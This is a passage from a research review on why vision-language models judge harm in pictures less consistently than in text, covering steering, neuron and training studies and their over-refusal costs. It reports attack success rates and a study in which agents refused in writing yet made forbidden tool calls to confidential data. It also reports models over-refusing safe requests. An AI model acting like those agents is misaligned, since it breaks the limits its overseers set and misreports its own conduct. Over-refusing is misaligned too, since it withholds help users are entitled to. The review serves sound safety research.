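A rate of 0.1% is only about five pictures, so the starting values are rough. Even so, discrimination clearly improved in Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, and probably in InternVL 3.5. Gemma 3 declined more than twice as many unsafe pictures as before, but its d′ hardly changed. It seems to have become more likely to refuse without getting better at telling the pictures apart.

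The refusal rate for unsafe pictures can be misleading on its own. With SASA, a method that trains a classifier on a model's hidden states, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe pictures, far more than with MARS. But it also refused 71.1% of safe ones, and its d′ was only 0.7.

Subtracting the average for plain pictures was essential in some models. Without that step, MARS made Molmo2 decline 99.2% of safe pictures and 97.1% of unsafe ones. Removing this offset, which all pictures share, made it possible to tell safe pictures from unsafe ones using a direction derived from text. This supports the geometric explanation more directly than a drop in attack success would.

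Tests on ordinary safe pictures may understate the over-refusal. Qwen3.5 declined to caption only 0.6% of safe pictures. MARS left the scores of four models on general tests almost unchanged, but it lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on one of those tests, MMMU, from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to "modest over-refusal", though the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers.

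A refusal direction may also have to be applied in a particular part of the VLM. *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (Han, Choi and Takahashi, 2026) found that a direction computed in one simple way affected behaviour when applied in the language model, but not in the image encoder, the adapter or the paths that merge images with text. It also found that behaviour depended on harmful text rather than the content of images.

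### Transferring safety awareness from text

Xiao and colleagues studied requests in which harmless text becomes dangerous when paired with a picture. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the picture. The researchers also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model seemed to have overlooked the hazard. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous object or activity but didn't recognise the danger. For example, one answer identified a firearm and gave advice on swapping its parts.

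Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), starts with a difference of means:

v = mean(harmful text that the model declined) − mean(risky picture requests that it answered)

Adding v to a hidden state makes refusal more likely, even for harmless requests. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked for the layer where v raised refusal much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. The difference was especially large at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers where steering most strongly triggers refusals. Xiao and colleagues interpret the direction at the earlier layer as a signal to check for risk, and the directions at the later layers as signals to refuse.

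They then trained v while keeping the VLM frozen. The loss penalises v for affecting risky requests less than it did at the start, and for changing the later hidden states or the output for harmless requests. Training took about 30 minutes on four GPUs.

Training the steering direction made Gemma-3-12B less safe by one measure. On SIUO, a set of requests in which the picture and the text each seem harmless, 11.4% of answers were unsafe with the untrained direction and 23.4% with the trained one. But the model scored 62.3 on MM-Vet with the trained direction, compared with 56.0 with the untrained one and 62.8 without steering.

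With the trained direction, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on SIUO that were unsafe fell from 46.7% to 19.8%, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. This is good evidence that the method does more than cause refusals. But SIUO contains only risky requests, so it doesn't test whether the model can tell them from similar harmless ones.

Some of the other results aren't fully independent of the training data. The risky training examples came from VLSBench, where Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 34.1% to 1.5%. The harmless ones came from MM-Vet, which the researchers also used to measure general ability. The scores on MME are more informative because they didn't use it for training. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2,390 before the correction and 2,389 after.

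SRT also didn't clearly reduce the difference between how the models handle pictures and text. On a benchmark with separate sets for each combination of safe and unsafe text and pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 64.5% for harmless text with an unsafe picture, and from 33.3% to 8.0% for unsafe text with a safe picture. The difference between the two rates hardly changed, from 59.2 to 56.5 percentage points, and it grew in the other three models. The sets contain different requests, so this is not a strict measure of the judgment gap, but SRT seems to have made the models more careful with both modalities without making them treat the two alike.

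### Steering with a dictionary of concepts

The methods so far use one or a few directions. In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built a dictionary of about 15,000 concepts. For each concept, they used CLIP to find captioned pictures that express it and others that don't, and took the difference between the model's average hidden states for the two groups. Another model then rated each concept as desirable or undesirable.

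DACO uses its concept dictionary to initialize a sparse autoencoder, which it trains on the VLM's hidden states. It labels an autoencoder direction undesirable if that direction is close enough to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and it labels desirable directions in the same way. While the VLM runs, DACO sets the undesirable directions to zero and strengthens the desirable ones by a fixed amount.

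For example, suppose a hidden state contains 0.7 of an undesirable direction a, 0.2 of a desirable direction b, and 0.5 of a neutral direction c. If steering removes all of a and adds a fixed 0.3 of b, the new state contains 0.5 of b and 0.5 of c.

On one safety benchmark, DACO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 0.442 to 0.990 according to one automated judge and from 0.652 to 0.984 according to another. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two judges' scores for the original model differ widely. DACO also lowered accuracy on MMMU, from 54.6% to 52.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 66.3% to 62.0% for InternVL3.5-8B. Steering increased the time per token by about 15%.

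DACO removes undesirable concepts, so like Safe-CLIP, it could suppress information that a model needs to judge a harmful picture. In one published example, the steered model condemned a harmful written request and explained why it was wrong, so suppression doesn't always prevent a moral judgment. A separate test would be needed to show whether this also holds when the harm appears only in a picture.

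### Moral judgments remain untested

None of these methods appears to have been tested on moral dilemmas or on whether a model judges matched pictures and text the same way. The main experiments count unsafe answers or refusals. Zou and colleagues' classification of requests as safe or unsafe comes closest to such a test.

ShiftDC's success on harmful requests might not carry over to dilemmas. It changes one direction, which separates harmful from harmless text. The model may represent the number of lives at stake, or whether harm is a means or a side effect, along other directions that ShiftDC doesn't change. Captions also limit what ShiftDC can restore. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-3.2-90B was less sensitive to whether harm was a means when given captions than when given plain text, so even a perfect match to the caption would not restore its full sensitivity to that distinction.

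Qu and colleagues' questions about risky and acceptable uses would be a useful test of whether a method restores the model's judgment or only makes it more cautious. If it only added caution, the model would condemn more pictures for both kinds of use. If it restored judgment, the model would condemn fewer pictures for acceptable uses and still condemn most pictures for risky uses.

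## What besides geometry could explain the inconsistency?

Xiao and colleagues' steering method made models more careful with both pictures and text, but left the difference between the two about as large as before. One possible reason is that the difference has causes that moving hidden states doesn't address. Researchers have proposed several, and they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
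|---|---|
| Image and text representations lie in different regions | Moving image representations towards text restores the verdict without new training on harm |
| Refusal responds mainly to words | Harm in a picture rarely causes a refusal unless the picture contains words |
| Models fail to combine the picture and the text | Errors occur even when a model judges each part correctly |
| Safety training includes too few harmful pictures | Adding such pictures corrects the verdicts, even if the modality gap remains |
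| Safety training transfers poorly in general | Similar failures occur with no image involved |
| Models store what they know about pictures and words separately | Safeguards taught in text don't cover the pictures a model produces |

Some of these compete with the geometric explanation. Others describe the same failure at another level.

### Refusal may respond mainly to words

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports an experiment, VISAFE-EVAL, that separates the effect of the words from the effect of the picture. The researchers started with 472 harmful requests and used three kinds of question: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the picture. Each question came with one of eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an everyday photograph, a harmful picture, or the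 request printed as an image in one of three styles. The table gives the share of answers in which each of the ten models refused:

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
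| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 24.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 17.5% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 8.4% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
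| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

When the request was harmful, changing the image moved a model's refusal rate by at most 14 points. The researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

That conclusion is too strong. Someone who asks a harmless, unrelated question should get an answer whatever picture is attached, so low refusal rates on those questions don't show that models ignore harmful pictures. The neutral question is a better test, since answering it means explaining what the picture shows. Four models refused it about 90% of the time, so a picture alone can cause a refusal. The other six refused it between 10% and 62% of the time.

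The choice of requests also limited how much an image could affect refusal rates. The researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so most refusal rates started near 100%. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, because in their tests a blank image changed refusal rates by up to 34 percentage points. Their tests included 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, for which refusal rates had much more room to change. Both results could be right if refusals depend on the text in clear cases but can change in borderline cases when an image is present.

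Zhang and colleagues also found that the picture's content hardly mattered for this shift. Across their 22 settings, the effect of an ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with that of a blank image. Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings they could compare. The geometric explanation predicts a shift common to all images, but the direction of the shift they found varies from model to model.

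Geometry alone doesn't easily explain the results for printed words. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained words, even though printed words and photographs pass through the same encoder and adapter. If models missed harms simply because they arrived as images, they should miss them about equally often in both. However, the printed words stated the harmful request outright, and a photograph of a scene usually shows less of what someone intends.

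### Pictures and text share some of the same neurons

The researchers then looked for the neurons that cause refusals in each model. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes for a token. They used a linear probe to pick out candidate neurons and replaced each candidate's value with its average over harmless requests. They counted a candidate as a safety neuron if this made a refusal less likely, and by more than the same change to 300 comparison neurons did. They repeated the search three times, because switching off some neurons can reveal others that take over their role.

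Tests with harmful text identified 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Tests with harmful pictures and a neutral question identified zero to nine, and switching those off had no consistent effect on new pictures.

Switching off the text neurons lowered the average refusal rate from 92% to 49% for harmful written requests, and from 65% to 46% when only the picture was harmful. In four models, it removed at least as large a share of the refusals for harmful pictures as for harmful written requests. So harmful pictures trigger refusal partly through the same neurons as harmful text, but many refusals of both kinds don't depend on these neurons. In some models, switching them off mostly removed stock refusal phrases and changed fewer of the decisions to refuse.

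The study also argues that a few directions in the hidden states capture harm in text, while harm in pictures is spread over at least 50. The published numbers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B don't clearly support this. Removing one picture direction lowered refusals by 30 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but removing one and 50 random directions lowered them by 5 and 25 points. The effect beyond chance was therefore 25 points with one direction and 28 with 50.

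The dependence on text neurons is compatible with the geometric explanation and may be the same fact described at the level of individual neurons. A neuron becomes active when the hidden state points in certain directions, so a shift away from those directions would make it less active. The two explanations would compete if the text neurons stayed inactive even after researchers moved a picture's hidden state to where the matching text lies. The study didn't test this.

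### Judging the parts correctly and the whole wrongly

A photograph of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless alone, but together they may suggest that someone is in danger. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries, and had people grade the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when a safe picture and safe text made an unsafe combination.

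The researchers also tested six models on the pictures alone and the texts alone. Their F1 scores, which average accuracy over the three grades, were as follows:

| Model | Picture alone | Text alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.6 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
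| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.6 | 64.9 | 60.8 |

Four of the six models scored about as well on pictures as on text, or better. If the image format generally kept these models from recognizing harm, we would expect lower scores on pictures. But the pictures and texts have different content, so the comparison doesn't measure a gap in judgment between the two formats.

Models do fail to combine what they see and read, but this failure accounts for a minority of their errors on combinations of pictures and text. In 34% of these errors, the model had judged both parts correctly, which Palaskar and colleagues treat as their clearest evidence of the failure. The six models' accuracy on each part implies that they judged both parts correctly in roughly 39% to 58% of all pairs, assuming that errors on pictures and text are unrelated. The 34% share among errors is lower, so misjudging a part does make an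 error on the whole more likely.

The study also suggests that models don't simply follow the words. Overall, their verdicts on combinations of picture and text agreed more with their verdicts on the text alone than with those on the picture alone. But when the verdicts on combinations were wrong, they agreed more with the picture verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these wrong verdicts scored nearly 0.4 with the picture verdicts and 0.15 with the text verdicts.

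Palaskar and colleagues then told five models to describe the picture, summarise the text and consider the two together before giving a verdict. The two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored about 9 points higher, while the other three changed by at most about 1 point. Describing the picture puts its content into words, which should help a model that overlooks harm because it is in an image. The stronger models' lack of improvement is some evidence against geometry as the main cause of their errors, although the picture was still part of the input.

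### Where the hazard gets lost

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* examines this failure inside the model. It uses pairs of images that share one question and differ only in a small edited region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. The researchers copied hidden states from the model's run on the safe image into its run on the unsafe image, one layer and one set of tokens at a time. If the verdict changed to "safe", those hidden states carried the information that decided it.

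The edited region carried this information in the early layers. The words after the image carried it in the middle layers, because their tokens draw on the image tokens, and the last token carried it from a certain layer on. When a model detected a hazard but still labeled the image safe, the edited region's hidden states changed as much as in pairs the model judged correctly. The hidden states of the words after the image changed only 9% to 20% as much, compared with 75% to 85% when the question was what the picture showed. The information was present in the edited region, but little of it reached the words after the image when the question was about safety.

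To repair this step, the researchers increased the influence of the image tokens that pushed the words after the image most towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had noticed but called safe. Steering the last token towards "unsafe", changing the verdict threshold, and strengthening all the image tokens each recovered at most 18. If a constant shift had caused these failures, changing the threshold should have corrected most of them.

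The researchers also compared harms that depend on one changed word with harms that depend on a changed part of the picture. The direction that sets the verdict was almost the same for both, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so these models don't seem to have a separate direction for harm in pictures. But every input in the comparison included an image, so the result can't show whether adding an image shifts hidden states along that direction.

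In these cases, the inconsistency could come from the model failing to combine the picture with the words, rather than from pictures shifting the verdict by a fixed amount. Geometry could still contribute by weakening the step that passes information from the picture to the words, which would fit Shanbhag and colleagues' results on early layers.

### Too few harmful pictures in training

Missing training data is the simplest explanation. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) summarises research showing that safety training on text alone is not enough for VLMs. It connects this to "mismatched generalization", the idea that a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training covers. LLaVA fits because it learned about harm from text and about pictures from everyday scenes. Captions that leave out much of what a picture shows may add to the problem.

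This explanation and the geometric one describe two parts of the same failure. In the two-dimensional example, Rule B fails only because there is a modality gap and the rule puts weight on modality. The encoder and the adapter determine the gap, and the training data determine the weight. Either closing the gap or adding the missing pictures to the training data would therefore prevent the failure.

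Missing data also doesn't predict which way a model will err. Training on text alone could equally produce a rule that condemns harmless pictures or one that approves harmful ones. The blank-image results also went in both directions, and the difference between the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that the training data can determine the direction.

The two explanations would lead to different predictions if a model had never learned to represent some harm in pictures, because shifting its hidden states could not then restore the verdict. Such missing representations can't explain all of the inconsistency, since D'Incà and colleagues' steering made several models better at telling unsafe pictures from safe ones without any training on harmful pictures.

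### Similar failures without any image

Safety training may fail to carry over to many new situations, not only to pictures. In *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to the similarly named paper by Liang and colleagues), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied AI agents that can use tools such as database searches. They asked six models for confidential data in six fields, including medicine, law and finance, and recorded both what the models wrote and which tools they used. In some cases, a model wrote that it had to protect the data while it was looking the data up.

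Every model still produced such contradictions when instructed to check that each action was authorised, and the researchers counted 219 in about 4,500 of these runs. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the runs in which it refused in writing.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The researchers scored the written reply after all the tool calls, so a model that opened a record, realised it was confidential and then declined to share it would count as refusing in words and disobeying in action. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a real contradiction. Even if this explanation is right, opening confidential records before thinking about them is still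 a safety problem.

Cartagena and Teixeira's study involved no images, so image geometry can't be the general reason that safety training fails to transfer, though it could still explain the failure for images. Geometry could also explain the failure more broadly if the hidden states that lead to a tool call lie in a different region from those that lead to a written refusal. The study didn't test this because the researchers used the models through online services and couldn't measure hidden states.

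### Models that also produce images

Unified models produce both images and text, so they can be used to test whether knowledge transfers between the two. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. About 6% of the checked details were wrong in the drawings, compared with about 45% in the descriptions.

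The researchers then trained two open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the people's hair, eyes and accessories far more accurately than they could name these features in writing, where they did little better than guessing. The researchers changed only the weights of the language model, which handles both pictures and words, so separate storage in an image network can't explain the result.

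Aerni and colleagues suspect the training data. A web page is more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of the poster, so a model gets little training in writing the description. If so, the finding is another case of missing data. It is also compatible with a geometric explanation, because one network can still store what it needs for drawing and for writing in different regions. The researchers didn't measure whether it does.

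Their safety experiment used a harmless concept as a stand-in for a forbidden one. They trained a model, using text only, to decline requests for pictures of the concept. It then declined 89% of requests that resembled its training but only 24% of other requests for the same pictures, and it could still draw the concept.

This result is weaker evidence about modalities than it seems, because every request in the test was written. The model failed to extend its refusals from some written requests to others, and a text-only model could fail in the same way. Poor transfer in general explains the result at least as well as separate knowledge for pictures and words does.

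Two larger tests suggest that unified models have more than one safety problem. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested 15 unified models and found more violations when the output was an image than when it was text. Some models recognised a request as harmful and produced the image anyway, so the failure again came after recognition. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) found that unified models were often less safe than the language models they were built on, even in text-only tasks. If ordinary VLM training also makes models less safe, some of the difference between a VLM and its original language model is unrelated to how the VLM represents images.

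### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would be to train four versions of the same VLM. The first would have ordinary training, the second would have a narrower modality gap, the third would have harmful pictures in its safety training, and the fourth would have both changes. The first two would get written descriptions of the same scenes instead of the pictures, so that all four learned about the same harms. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* compares only the first two versions, and no published study appears to have trained all four.

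The two-dimensional example shows what to look for. Rule B's margin on the harmful image, meaning how far its score lies above the threshold, is 0.8 minus the size of the weight times the gap. A negative margin means that the rule misses the harm. Suppose one repair cuts the gap to a third, and harmful pictures in training cut the weight to a third:

| Safety training | Gap of 1.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
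| Text only (weight −1) | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| With harmful pictures (weight −1/3) | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Either repair alone raises the margin by 0.8, but adding the second raises it by only another 0.27. The gains should overlap like this if the gap and the missing data are two aspects of the same cause, whereas with separate causes the second repair should add the full 0.8. Researchers would need to measure the log odds of answering "unsafe", because percentages level off near 100% and would make the second repair look weak in either case.

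The test items should come in near-identical pairs, one safe and one unsafe, as in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. Each scene would appear once as a picture and once as a full description with a blank image. For each item, researchers would ask what the scene contains and whether the activity is acceptable, and would also request help with it. If refusal depends mainly on words, training might improve the verdicts on pictures while the models kept helping. If the problem is a failure to combine the picture with the question, all four versions would still miss harms that arise only from the two together, and giving the image more weight would help detect some of these harms.

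Researchers could also check the mechanism directly by measuring how much the direction that sets the verdict overlaps with the modality-induced shift. If missing data caused the overlap, training on harmful pictures should reduce it, even if the distance between images and text stays the same.

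## Does training on images directly work better than changing the geometry?

Adding harmful pictures to a model's safety training should correct a rule like Rule B without moving image representations closer to text. Several studies have trained models this way, rewarding the right verdict or response without constraining the hidden states. In LLaVA, this substantially improved verdicts on harmful pictures, while REGAP barely helped when the harm was in the picture. However, the two results come from different tests, and direct training can also teach a model to condemn too much.

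### Rewarding the right verdict

Qu and colleagues tried to repair LLaVA-7B's verdicts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. They trained on about 1,250 of their unsafe pictures and an equal number of safe photographs from ImageNet. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model answers a question about a picture, such as whether it is safe for social media.
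2. A small text classifier reads the answer and scores whether its verdict matches the picture's label.
3. PPO adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training maximises

R + λ · entropy − β · KL, where R = log p + γ · length

p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct verdict. If p is 0.9, log p is −0.11, and if p is 0.1, it is −2.30. The length term stops the model from earning the reward with a bare "No". The entropy term favours varied answers, so that the model keeps trying alternatives. KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of the original model, and subtracting it protects the model's other abilities.

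The researchers compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a given answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer one answer over another. The latter two methods need example answers, but GPT-4V couldn't supply them because it often declined to discuss the unsafe pictures. The researchers instead used a fixed template that stated the verdict and named the concept.

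The table shows their results, with d′ calculated from the first two columns. SMID is a separate collection of morally positive and negative images, and NSFW is a set of mostly sexual images.

| Training | Unsafe pictures condemned | Safe pictures condemned | d′ | General ability | Accuracy on SMID | Accuracy on NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 3.8% | 1.8 | 70.8 | 67.4% | 95.8% |
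| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.4% | 2.0% | 4.0 | 55.8 | 63.0% | 98.8% |
| DPO | 31.3% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 65.6 | 58.6% | 93.6% |
| PPO | 88.4% | 7.8% | 2.6 | 68.7 | 71.8% | 99.6% |

Over-refusal doubled with PPO, to 7.8% of safe pictures. The higher d′ means the model also got better at telling safe and unsafe pictures apart, so the improvement isn't just extra caution. But the safe pictures were ImageNet photographs of ordinary objects and animals, which are easy to recognise as safe. The researchers didn't repeat their test on acceptable uses of unsafe concepts, where the untrained model already condemned too many pictures. All the training labels treat a concept such as the Confederate flag as unsafe, so PPO could well have made that problem worse.

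Supervised fine-tuning looks best on the researchers' own pictures, but its accuracy on SMID fell below the original model's. This may be because the safe and unsafe training pictures came from different collections, so the model could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the harm. Fine-tuning on a template also made the model's open-ended answers worse, which accounts for most of its loss of general ability.

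PPO gained 4.4 percentage points on SMID, but 37.4 on the unsafe pictures in the researchers' own test set. SMID is the more informative of the two outside tests because it includes morally positive images, whereas the other consists mostly of sexual images, so a model can improve on it simply by condemning more.

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores on visual tests without teaching a model to use pictures. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models without the images and then tested them with images. A model with 3 billion parameters still made about half the usual gain, and one with 7 billion made nearly four fifths. They propose making the image necessary for a correct answer. Qu and colleagues' training meets that condition because it pairs the same five questions with both safe and unsafe pictures.

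We don't know how far PPO closed the judgment gap, because the researchers didn't retest LLaVA-7B on the text questions after training. Before training, the model condemned 94.5% of the concepts when they were presented in words. If that figure stayed the same, the trained model's score of 88.4% on pictures would leave a gap of about 6 points, but training may have changed its answers to the text questions too.

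### When the question gives the picture away

Some earlier research suggested that harmful pictures weren't needed in training, because training on text alone did about as well on multimodal safety tests. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced this result to the tests. In many of them, the question repeats the harm in the picture, so a model can decline without looking at the picture. For example, a picture of gambling comes with a question about setting up a gambling site.

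A safety classifier labeled each question in four existing test sets, once with its picture and once without. In each set, it labeled fewer than 1% of the items unsafe with the picture but safe without it. On one of these sets, fine-tuning on text raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of safe responses from 51.1% to 95.8%, while fine-tuning on pictures and text raised it to 81.9%.

VLSBench removes the leak. It has 2,241 pairs in which the question seems harmless and only the picture reveals the danger. The researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B generate harmful questions. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions in neutral terms and filtered out those that still gave the harm away or had lost their original meaning. A response counts as safe if the model declines or gives a warning. With supervised fine-tuning, the rates of safe responses were:

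| Model | No safety training | Text only | Pictures and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training with pictures worked better in all three models. Preference methods raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate further, to 27.0% with DPO and 35.5% with PPO. But text-only training gave Qwen2-VL-7B 83% of the improvement it got from training with both pictures and text, so what this model learned from text affected its responses to harmful pictures.

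The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the training sets differ in other ways. Every VLSBench pair is unsafe, so a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score. This is a concern for the fine-tuning with pictures, which used a dataset called VLGuard. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which VLGuard training raised a newer Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-looking requests from 21% to 95%. Fine-tuning with pictures also cut Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-Vet score from 53.8 to 30.3, while text-only training cut it to 46.5.

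Two further experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that the picture format isn't the only obstacle. On a subset of 500 pairs, a prompt telling LLaVA-1.5-7B to consider safety raised its rate to 44.5%, higher than any of the training methods achieved on the full set. The prompt may have made the model more cautious in general, or the model may be able to connect the picture with the question but usually fail to do so. On a subset of 200 pairs, replacing pictures with captions raised the rate from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. If the models had missed the danger mainly because it was shown in an image, captions should have helped both much more.

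### Training on pairs that differ only in the picture

A model can't judge safety from the question alone if the same question is safe with one picture and unsafe with another. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, built a dataset of 53,101 queries that includes 10,115 training pairs based on this principle. They used an image editor to add danger to pictures or remove it, and left the questions unchanged. Both safe and unsafe pictures were edited, so traces of editing don't show which is which. This avoids the problem of separate collections in Qu and colleagues' training.

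One part of the loss rewards the model for making an answer more likely with the picture it fits than with the other picture. A second part is ordinary DPO, which compares two answers to the same query.

The average rate of safe responses across eight safety tests rose from 71.5% to 96.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 80.8% to 96.9% for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 92.0% to 96.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Wu and colleagues also report a better balance between safety and over-refusal than with earlier training sets. The advantage over the best earlier set was only 0.8 to 1.4 points on the safety tests. Both the data and the loss differ in that comparison, so we can't tell how much the paired pictures contributed.

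These rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Wu and colleagues report a safe-response rate of 80.1% for the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B on VLSBench, while Hu and colleagues report 13.8%. Scores from different papers therefore can't show which training method is best, even when the model and the test have the same names.

### Unlearning harm in one modality

A model that stops producing harmful answers in one modality may also stop in the other. *One Modality to Forget Them All* tests this in both directions with machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular content. The loss makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, and penalises changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. The study covers LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect their image and language networks in different ways.

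Unlearning on text reduced attack success rates on pictures to below 5% in all three models. These were pictures of printed requests, not photographs of harmful scenes, so the result mainly shows that the models applied what they had learned from typed words to printed words. The models did worse on a more varied set of printed requests, failing to refuse 58% to 69% of them, although a safety classifier labelled only 16% to 39% of the responses harmful.

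Transfer from pictures to text was weaker. After unlearning on pictures with harmful requests, LLaVA failed to refuse 40% of 72 text requests about the same topics, down from 74%. The rate fell from 100% to 32% for IDEFICS and from 95% to 3% for InstructBLIP. The researchers attribute InstructBLIP's result to its adapter, which compresses each picture into 32 tokens and so links pictures and text more closely.

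The proposed method, CrossInf, restricts unlearning to the parts of the language model that most affect both modalities. It cut the share of LLaVA's text responses that the classifier labelled harmful from 13.9% to 1.4%, and cut the other two models' shares to zero. But the share of prompts that LLaVA failed to refuse rose from 40% to 43%, though some of its responses to those prompts were incoherent rather than harmful. Among the models' responses after unlearning, the classifier missed 74% of those that human raters considered unsafe.

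The study also compared changes to different parts of the models and found that only changes to the language model carried over from pictures to text. Changes to the image encoder or the adapter couldn't have carried over, because a text-only request never passes through either of them. The experiment doesn't rule out that changing them would help with pictures.

### Replacing words with pictures

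Training could also aim at consistency in general, rather than at harm. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in ordinary multiple-choice questions with pictures of the same things, so a question about a deck of cards might show the cards. They call the resulting loss of accuracy a modality gap, but they measure behaviour, not the distance between representations.

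The test covered 42 models and 1,516 questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures per question. Accuracy fell in every model, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and by 19.6 on average. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Prompting the others to reason step by step did not reliably reduce their losses.

Two controls help explain the drop. Adding blank white pictures to the original text changed accuracy by at most 1 point in nine models. Replacing the words with pictures of the same printed words lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points in seven of those models, much less than photograph-like pictures did. Most of the drop in these seven models therefore came from difficulty working out what a picture stood for, rather than from visual input itself. Weak recognition is a different problem from the failures in which a model identifies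 a hazard and still approves the picture.

To reduce the drop, Hua and colleagues made 116,722 training samples by replacing words with pictures in ordinary user requests. They kept the answers unchanged, so the model had to respond to the picture as it would to the word. Before this training, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 23.2 points when pictures replaced words. Training on the samples cut that loss by 6.5 points, to 16.7, while training a copy on the same samples as plain text raised it to 26.8. The picture training did not noticeably reduce performance on text or on standard visual tests.

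More training compute appears to help much less. Among open models that don't reason before answering, the drop was only 2.8 points smaller for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, eliminating a drop of 25.5 points would take about a billion times more compute. This estimate is rough, because compute explained only a quarter of the variation between models and the sample excluded the newest ones. The study also doesn't show that a model that answers exam questions consistently would judge harm consistently.

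### Comparing the three approaches

No study has compared an adapter loss, steering and direct training on the same model and the same pairs of pictures and texts. Their separate results suggest different strengths:

| Approach | Data | Cost | Effect on general ability | New kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter loss (REGAP) | Captioned pictures, with no examples of harm | Repeats the adapter's pretraining and the later tuning | Average score fell by about 1 point | Little benefit when the harm was in the picture |
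| Steering | From plain coloured pictures and text requests to a dictionary of 15,000 concepts | Little or no training, but extra work at run time | Usually a small loss, but a quarter of correct answers in one case | Text-based directions partly carry over to pictures, with mixed results across models |
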